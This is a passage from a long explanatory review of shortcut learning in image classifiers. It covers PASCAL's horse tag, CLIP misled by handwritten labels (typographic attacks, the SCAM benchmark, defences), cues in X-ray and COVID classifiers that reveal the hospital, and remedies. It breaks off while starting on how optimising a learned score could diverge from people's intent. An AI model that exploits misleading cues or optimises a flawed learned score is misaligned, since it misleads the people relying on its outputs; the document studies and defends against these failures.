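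Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse", while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse", which it had not done without the tag.

The classifier also used cues other than the tag, which was missing from four-fifths of the horse pictures. A program that grouped similar relevance maps found that the classifier recognised horses in four ways. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The third used the horse and rider, and the fourth used hurdles and other things found at riding events.

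The same program found a shortcut in the convolutional network. Lapuschkin and colleagues had made the training pictures square by repeating the pixels at the borders, which added strips of plain blue to many pictures of aeroplanes. The network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. They had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye.

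They think the network ignored the horse tag because it had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which includes zebras and a type of horse. But deep networks don't always ignore the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG network trained on the same collection gave the tag high relevance in a horse picture. A relevance map of one picture is weaker evidence than removing the tag and running the network again.

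### When CLIP reads the label

The horse detector responded to the tag as a visual pattern because it could not read. CLIP can recognize written words, and they can affect its classification more than the object they are attached to. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits the discovery to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that CLIP classifies an object with a handwritten label as whatever is written on the label.

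*Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) shows CLIP classifying an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 per cent confidence. The text didn't always determine CLIP's answer. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP classify by the picture instead, and it recognised a garden spider with 81 per cent confidence despite writing in the picture. These are single examples, and CLIP's confidence also depends on which captions the tester offers as alternatives.

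CLIP was trained to match images with their web captions. Reading helps with this task because captions often repeat the words on a sign or a book cover. The words can mislead CLIP when someone asks it to identify an object that has the wrong label on it.

Later models have the same weakness. According to *Not What You Asked For*, the SCAM benchmark tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with misleading words, and their accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average. Words added digitally had much the same effect as handwritten ones. Other researchers have traced the problem to some of the attention heads in CLIP's later layers. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between parts of the picture, and these ones pass information about written words to the summary that CLIP compares with the captions.

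*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that suppresses these components without retraining the network. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes an earlier defence that adds a trained prefix to the class names and leaves the image network unchanged. It reports that the prefix raised accuracy by 9.6 per cent on pictures with digitally added words and 17.7 per cent on photographs of real labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.6 per cent on average.

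### Deleting nine-tenths of the picture

Anyone can see a tag or a written label once they know where to look. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found cues that people can't recognise at all, by deleting as much of each picture as possible. (This is not the Carter who worked on activation atlases.)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels. The program replaces each one in turn with the average colour, deletes the pixel whose replacement lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats the search among the rest. Ranking every pixel this way takes about 525,000 runs of the network. The program then keeps only as many of the last remaining pixels as the network needs to reach a chosen confidence. ImageNet pictures are much larger, so the program uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every pixel at once and deletes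 many at a time.

Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, needed on average only 9.14 per cent of an image's pixels to stay at least 90 per cent confident in its classification. Across 1,000 pictures, these pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. In a picture of a pizza, they showed mainly the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

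The search method may explain some of the concentration of pixels at the borders. When Carter and colleagues used the gradient method on CIFAR-10, the remaining pixels were mostly near the edges, unlike many of those left by the slower search. They point out that both results are valid, because the program checks that the network is still confident in the label when given only the remaining pixels. But this check shows only that the border pixels are enough to produce the label. When given the whole picture, the network may also rely on the pizza.

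Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, each reduced to 5 per cent of its pixels (about 51). The four people got 19.2 per cent right on average. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and people shown whole pictures get about 94 per cent. A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures correctly classified 95.2 per cent of whole test pictures and 94.8 per cent of its reduced ones.

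To check whether the network was just overconfident about meaningless dots, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels of each training picture and tested them on the selected pixels of unseen pictures. The ResNet-18s reached 95.0 per cent accuracy. An Inception v3 trained on 10 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet pictures reached 71.4 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for one trained on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns that predict the label.

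This conclusion needs a qualification, because the program selected each test picture's pixels after the original network had classified the whole picture. It kept the pixels that best supported the network's answer, so their positions may reveal that answer. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn the class from the positions alone. Pixels chosen at random can't reveal the answer through their positions, and ResNet-18s trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels reached 51.3 per cent accuracy. That is five times better than guessing, so a few scattered pixels do predict the label, but it is far below 95 per cent.

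Test accuracy can't expose such cues if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The horse tag also appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL's test set, so a detector that relies on it gets a higher score. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article about Carter and colleagues' work, suggests that developers of a self-driving car could instead find the smallest part of a picture that the classifier still labels "stop sign" and check whether it shows a sign or a tree branch.

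### Cameras and compression

Some traces are invisible even in a whole picture. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 networks for information about how a picture had been made. They left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features to identify, for example, which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had. Using features from some networks trained on captions, as CLIP is, the classifier was right over 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. Every caption-trained network also contained some information about the camera's manufacturer, even when they covered 95 per cent of the picture to hide what it showed.

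To test whether this information affects what the networks recognise, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a program had to find its match by comparing features. With some networks, it succeeded almost every time when the rest of the collection came from the other type of camera, but the success rate could fall below 85 per cent when the rest came from the same type as the given photograph. In those failures, the program ranked a different scene taken with the same type of camera as more similar than the same scene taken with the other type.

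In a later paper, *Invisible Shortcuts*, the same group (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suspected that networks learn these traces because the traces are correlated with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. ImageNet's classes also differ slightly in their JPEG settings. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association between class and settings was 0.047 for the usual 1,000 classes and 0.067 for ImageNet-21K. Networks trained on ImageNet-21K were also more sensitive to the traces.

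Two collections differ in many ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also varied the correlation between JPEG setting and class directly. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 for each of several values of p from 0 to 100 per cent.

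As p rose, the networks' features contained more information about the JPEG setting, and also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed at first but dropped when the correlation was strong. Accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed in the same way as the training set. A developer with only the recompressed test set would have thought the network that depended most on the JPEG setting was the best.

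At 100 per cent, the network's features reflected the compression rather than the content, at least in the two classes that Stojnić and colleagues plotted. The features for those classes were almost completely mixed, while pictures with different JPEG settings were clearly separated. But the network can't have relied on the setting alone, because about 45 classes shared each one.

The effect is much smaller with ImageNet's natural correlations. Stojnić and colleagues classified test pictures by comparing their features with those of labelled pictures. In one arrangement, only labelled pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's JPEG setting, and in the other, only pictures of the wrong classes did. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two. The difference was 4.2 points for resizing, and 3.5 points for camera type in the task of finding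 the second photograph. Randomly changing colours, removing colour and blurring pictures during training reduced these differences to 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6 points, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

How a picture was made matters more in medicine, where hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect signs of pneumonia and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, and is 0.5 for guessing.

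| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the bottom row is much higher than the same network's score at either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital helps in the combined test set because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861.

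Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but removing it wouldn't have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

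Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can identify the hospital also uses that information to diagnose pneumonia. They put together five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
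|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to do on patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error for its results overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The main danger there was that its score of 0.931 on patients from the two original hospitals would have led a doctor in Indiana to expect too much.

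### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of uninfected patients. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

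DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the diagnosis meant something different in the two collections. The published X-rays probably showed clearer signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But performance still fell when they counted Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on new Spanish ones and poorly on the first collection. The Spanish X-rays all came from one region, but those of infected and uninfected patients were still in separate collections, from different periods and partly different hospitals.

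Relevance maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the patients' shoulders, as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Both figures come from one pair of X-rays, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

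Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either might be associated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals. They conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. The drop in performance between hospitals supports about half of that claim, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead. Such a network might do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

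### More recent clinical evidence

Classifiers still often perform worse on new X-rays. *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.952 on X-rays from the training hospital and 0.859 on X-rays from elsewhere. Five other methods tested in the same way also did worse on the outside X-rays.

A drop in performance on new data doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, and it can happen within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed from and 0.67 on the other, which covered a longer part of the pandemic. Changes in the disease, the patients or the equipment could each have contributed to the drop.

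Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a collection before training a diagnostic classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell infected patients from uninfected ones, the collection contains a shortcut. The networks could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three included X-rays from BIMCV, where DeGrave and colleagues got their X-rays of infected Spanish patients. This result is compatible with DeGrave and colleagues' findings, because they took their X-rays of uninfected patients from a separate collection, and markers and posture can differ even when sharpness and contrast do not.

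*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found few COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. It presents free software that checks large collections for such problems and selects X-rays for people to inspect. Many classifiers still haven't been tested even at a second hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review of recent models, lists a 2024 model for severe pneumonia on CT scans, developed with 115 patients from a single centre, that had an AUC of 0.975 on its test set.

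## What the cases share: why training selects these features and what removes them

The main cases differ in how researchers found the inputs and in what the classifier responded to.

| Case | How researchers found it | Where the cue lies | Can people see it? | Do real pictures trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Random alterations or gradient ascent | Colours and repeated parts of the object | Yes, but not as an object | Not shown |
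| Fingers and tench | Ranking small patches of photographs | Hands holding the fish | Yes | Fingers score highly; no reported test on hands alone |
| Feeders and hummingbirds | Generated images, then a search for photographs | An object near the bird | Yes | Yes, with no bird present |
| Backgrounds | Cutting up and recombining photographs | The scenery | Yes | Yes, probably including new camera-trap sites |
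| Adversarial perturbations | Following the gradient of the loss | Faint patterns across the picture | No | Some patterns occur in photographs, but the errors need deliberate changes |
| Tag on horse pictures | Relevance maps | A corner of the picture | Yes | Yes, in about a fifth of horse pictures |
| Camera and compression traces | Training a second classifier on the features | The whole picture | No | Yes, by a few percentage points |
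| Hospital of an X-ray | Testing on several hospitals | Markers and the look of the whole X-ray | Partly | Yes |

The imagined goldfish detector would belong with the backgrounds.

In nearly every row, the cue predicts the label in the training pictures, and training rewards only predicting the label. The exceptions are some perturbations, which exploit errors specific to one network, and perhaps some fooling images. But this shared cause doesn't yet explain why a network would rely on a cue that is sometimes wrong when the object is always a reliable guide.

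### A cue that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a classifier has to tell goldfish from tench in 1,000 photographs. The setting, an aquarium or a riverbank, matches the species in 950 of them. The shape of the fins matches in all 1,000, but its signal is only a tenth as strong. The score is

w₁ × setting + w₂ × fins,

where the setting is +1 or −1, the fins are +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "goldfish". In each training step, every photograph pushes a feature's weight up by the strength of the feature times the classifier's remaining doubt, which is 1 minus its confidence in the right label. If the feature points to the wrong species, the photograph pushes the weight down instead.

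| Stage of training | Confidence in the right label, 950 typical photographs | Confidence in the right label, 50 exceptions | Average push on the setting | Average push on the fins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Setting learned | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0.0095 |
| Exceptions memorised too | 95% | 95% | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The weight of the setting at first grows nine times as fast as the weight of the fins. When it reaches about 2.9, the classifier is 95 per cent confident about the typical photographs, and these now push the fins' weight only a tenth as hard as before. (The table ignores the little that the fins have contributed by then.)

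This classifier would eventually recover, because it keeps misclassifying the 50 exceptions and those errors push it towards using the fins. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions by incidental details, such as a particular pebble, and then very little pushes it towards using the fins.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern on Waterbirds, their dataset of birds pasted onto water or land. The background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 show a water bird on land. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned to classify every training picture correctly, including those 56. It correctly classified 97.3 per cent of new pictures in the same proportions, but only 60.0 per cent for the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

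*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the effect gradient starvation, because frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones need. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i and zⱼ the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that this happens between two interacting features in a simplified, very wide network with two classes. Their illustration is a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move in the book right and has no reason to learn chess.

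One proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. This holds back the strong feature and lets the network learn weaker ones. It was tested on telling blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent.

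In another test, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label during training but usually pointed to the wrong label afterwards. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, although Pezeshki and colleagues tuned it on the test conditions. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, it followed the colour as an ordinary network did, but less confidently. This meant that when the digits were present, their shape could outweigh the colour.

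### Simple features and large ones

The setting in the example had an early advantage because its signal was stronger. Features can also differ in how complicated a rule they require. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes along one feature. One cut is enough if one class has low values and the other high values, but seven bands that alternate between the classes need six cuts.

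Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with 50 features. One feature separated the classes with a single cut and was right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other 49 was always right, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes. The networks scored about 95 per cent on new data. Scrambling the simple feature lowered their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the other 49 made no difference. When the simple feature was removed before training, the same networks reached 100 per cent, so they were able to learn the others.

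Networks also preferred the simpler feature in pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicles alone. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem on these datasets. But there is no obvious way to count cuts for water and fins in a photograph, so the experiments don't establish that water is the simpler feature.

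In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the two were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the size difference was large enough, it relied on the larger shape more than the best possible classifier would, even when that shape was the less reliable one. The best possible classifier would still give the less reliable shape some weight, because its colour also helps predict the label.

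Linear networks showed almost no such bias. Making a feature ten times stronger doesn't change what a linear classifier can achieve, because a weight a tenth as large cancels the change. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to create the bias, and deeper networks had more of it. Hermann and colleagues derived, with some approximations, that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

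In experiments on Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or taking away the background's colour each made the background less available and improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. This is the best evidence here about photographs, and it suggests that water could matter so much to a fish classifier partly because it usually covers more of the picture than the fish does.

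### When a network might abandon a shortcut

These accounts describe what a network learns first, but it may change its mind later in training. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that this depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They assume that a network using a shortcut needs larger weights than one using the object. Weight decay would then slowly move the network from the shortcut to the object, after a delay of roughly

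(1 / ηλ) × ln(V_shortcut / V_object) steps,

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the decay, and each V the sum of the squared weights. If ηλ is 0.0001 and the shortcut needs ten times the squared weights, the delay is about 23,000 steps. Decay that is too weak would leave the shortcut in place, and decay that is too strong would prevent the network from learning much at all.

The evidence for this is mixed. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 pictures and varied how often the colour matched the class. Accuracy on pictures without borders was 78.2 per cent when the colour matched half the time, 58.5 per cent when it matched 95 per cent of the time, and 10.2 per cent, about the same as guessing, when it always matched. This supports the point that exceptions help, but it doesn't test the role of weight size. When they varied the weight decay, a ResNet-18 did best at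 a medium setting, as predicted, but their smaller network did best with weak decay. The predicted relationship between decay and delay did not appear either.

The argument also contradicts itself by defining shortcut solutions as those with larger weights, then assuming they have smaller ones to explain why training reaches them first. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7 and 9 per cent at every setting. Sagawa and colleagues had found that a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual strength lowered worst-group accuracy on that dataset from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent under ordinary training. Truong and Truong attribute the failure on Waterbirds to the lack of a clear difference in weight size between shortcut and object solutions, so developers have no dependable rule for photographs.

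### Learned in place of the object, or alongside it

The goldfish passage relies on the assumption that a detector whose generated image shows only water has learned water in place of goldfish. Researchers can test this kind of assumption with Waterbirds, because they can show a network the birds without the scenery. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of the dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

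| Training pictures | Tested on birds with scenery | Tested on birds against plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds against plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on birds on grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background could have a larger effect on the score. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a picture's logits are close to the sum of the logits for the bird and for the background. Suppose a water bird adds 2 to the "water bird" score and a land background subtracts 3. The bird then scores 2 on grey but −1 on land, where the network misclassifies it.

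The bottom row shows that a network can misclassify mixed pictures without having learned scenery as a cue. A network trained only on grey backgrounds can't have learned that cue, yet it scored just 75.2 per cent when scenery was present, perhaps because the scenery was unfamiliar.

If the classifier already computes the bird's features but gives them too little weight, changing the weights should be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers that compute features and replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. A penalty pushed the weights of useless features to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because relying on the background had improved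 accuracy on the common combinations.

These networks therefore learned the background as well as the bird, not in place of it, and gave the background too much weight. The same could be true of a goldfish detector that produces a picture of water. A developer could check by retraining the detector's last layer on pictures that include empty ponds and goldfish out of water.

Pretraining on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, may have supplied some of the bird features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results with networks that had not been pretrained, using pictures like Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and vehicles. When the simple half matched the label 95 or 99 per cent of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder half with high accuracy. When the simple half always matched, recovery still worked if the harder half showed digits or clothes, but not if it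 showed cars and trucks. With cars and trucks, it is closer to the truth to say that the network learned the simple half in place of the harder one.

Retraining the last layer also can't separate a cue from the object if one feature responds to both. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined this with photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had coloured patches on the skin, so the researchers added patches to some malignant pictures for retraining and testing.

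| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues found units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch in the image but to the patch when there was one. The retrained layer still used some of these units. They warn that the maps behind this finding may be inaccurate.

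Adding a patch barely changed the ordinary network's accuracy on malignant lesions, so the patch probably wasn't the main reason it missed them. Benign pictures outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, and much of the improvement may come from retraining on equal numbers of each. The retrained network also did much better on malignant pictures with an added patch than on those without one, so it may have learned to recognise the added patches, which would be a new shortcut.

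### What each remedy has to know in advance

Most remedies require someone to identify the misleading cue first. The table compares their results for the worst group on Waterbirds.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting balanced data | Which cue to balance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Discarding pictures until the groups are equal | The group of every training picture | 74.9% | 89.1% |
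| Group-robust training | The group of every training picture | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Retraining the last layer | The group of each picture in a small set | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Generative classifier | Nothing about the cue | 32.2% | 79.4% |

The networks in the first four rows were pretrained on ImageNet, but the generative classifier in the last row was not, so its results aren't comparable with the others. Differences in training also explain why the figures for ordinary training vary.

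Balancing the data addresses the cause directly, because a cue that matches the label only half the time no longer predicts it. But balancing can be expensive or wasteful. Equalising the original Waterbirds groups by discarding pictures leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Swapping backgrounds automatically avoids this waste but only deals with cues in the background.

More varied data can help even when it is not perfectly balanced. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, changing about one training picture in twenty so that the background no longer matched the object raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4 to 73.8 per cent. But the data has to include exceptions to the misleading pattern, and size alone does not ensure this. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large collections contain systematic biases.

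Group-robust training leaves the data alone and changes what the network minimises. Instead of the average loss, it lowers the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ the largest, over groups g, of [average loss in group g].

Sagawa and colleagues found that group-robust training isn't enough for a network that can memorise its training set. Once the loss is close to zero on every picture, it is close to zero in every group, so the method has nothing left to correct. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with or without it. When they stopped training early, so that the network couldn't fit every picture, group-robust training reached 88.3 per cent on CelebA and 86.0 per cent on Waterbirds. Ordinary training did worse with early stopping, at 25.0 and 6.7 per cent, because a network that can't fit every picture fails on the small groups first.

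Retraining the last layer needs far fewer labelled groups and takes minutes, but it can only use features the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape by retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent.

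Later work reduces the need for labels further. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer on a part of the training set that the first network never saw and so can't have memorised. They give extra weight to pictures that network predicted poorly. In the goldfish example, the 50 exceptions would get extra weight because the network's confidence on them was only 5 per cent. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports good results using group labels only to choose among trained models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining on even an unbalanced set can improve worst-group accuracy, and that the first explanation the researchers tested for this failed.

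Group labels can make a large difference even when researchers use them only for tuning. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to pictures an early version of the network got wrong, reached a reported worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds when researchers tuned it with group labels. When researchers in another comparison tuned it for ordinary accuracy and trained the network from scratch, it scored 32.9 per cent, hardly better than ordinary training. The lack of pretraining probably accounts for part of that difference.

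### Classifiers that model the whole picture

That second comparison comes from Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. (This is not the Li who studied non-robust features.) An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the picture given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

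p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

Li and colleagues classified pictures with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture of a given class. To classify a picture, their program adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible label. It repeats this with different noise and picks the label with the smallest average error.

Unlike the detector in the goldfish example, a generative classifier doesn't run out of things to learn from typical pictures. Once it can draw water, it still has to learn to draw the fish, including the fins. Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradient from typical examples during training on a text task. It soon fell almost to zero for an ordinary classifier but rose slightly for a generative one. Adding a general text-generation task to the ordinary classifier's training didn't help, and larger ordinary image classifiers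 did no better on Waterbirds.

The generative classifiers were the most accurate under changed conditions on all five benchmarks. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set, they reached 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.3 per cent for ordinary training. On CelebA's worst group, they reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for ordinary training, but were only 0.5 points ahead of the best alternative.

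In tests on artificial data, with a cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and an object feature that varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. An ordinary classifier needed thousands. When the object feature varied four times as much, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one. It gives the most weight to whatever is most consistent within a class, which may well be the water if every goldfish photograph contains it.

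These results only indirectly test Nguyen and colleagues' 2014 suggestion that a model that estimates how probable a picture is might be harder to fool. Li and colleagues tested real pictures and text with misleading cues, and their classifiers only compare labels, so the picture's overall probability, p(x), cancels out. Suppose a meaningless pattern has a log probability of −10,000 as a goldfish and −10,020 as a tench. It is extremely improbable as either, but if the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "goldfish" more than 99.9999 per cent confidence. To get the protection suggested in 2014, the classifier would also have to reject pictures with a low p(x).

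Another obstacle is the amount of computation that classifying with these models currently takes, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and, say, 100 noise samples for each, classifying one photograph would take 100,000 runs of the network.

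## Whether the failures extend to systems that optimise a learned concept

A classifier only labels the pictures it is given. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, are more concerned with systems that use a learned score to choose actions. Such a system might learn from examples which outcomes people want, then search for the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest. Fooling images and adversarial perturbations are part of the argument that such a search could go badly.

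### Right almost everywhere

Even if a learned score agrees with people's judgement on nearly all ordinary outcomes, a system that searches for the highest score may find an outcome unlike anything in its training data. The score may then differ from people's judgement, as it does when the image a classifier scores highest as a "cat" is a patch of noise.

Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long to fit between the spheres, so the network would still misclassify some points.

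Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network computes

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ²

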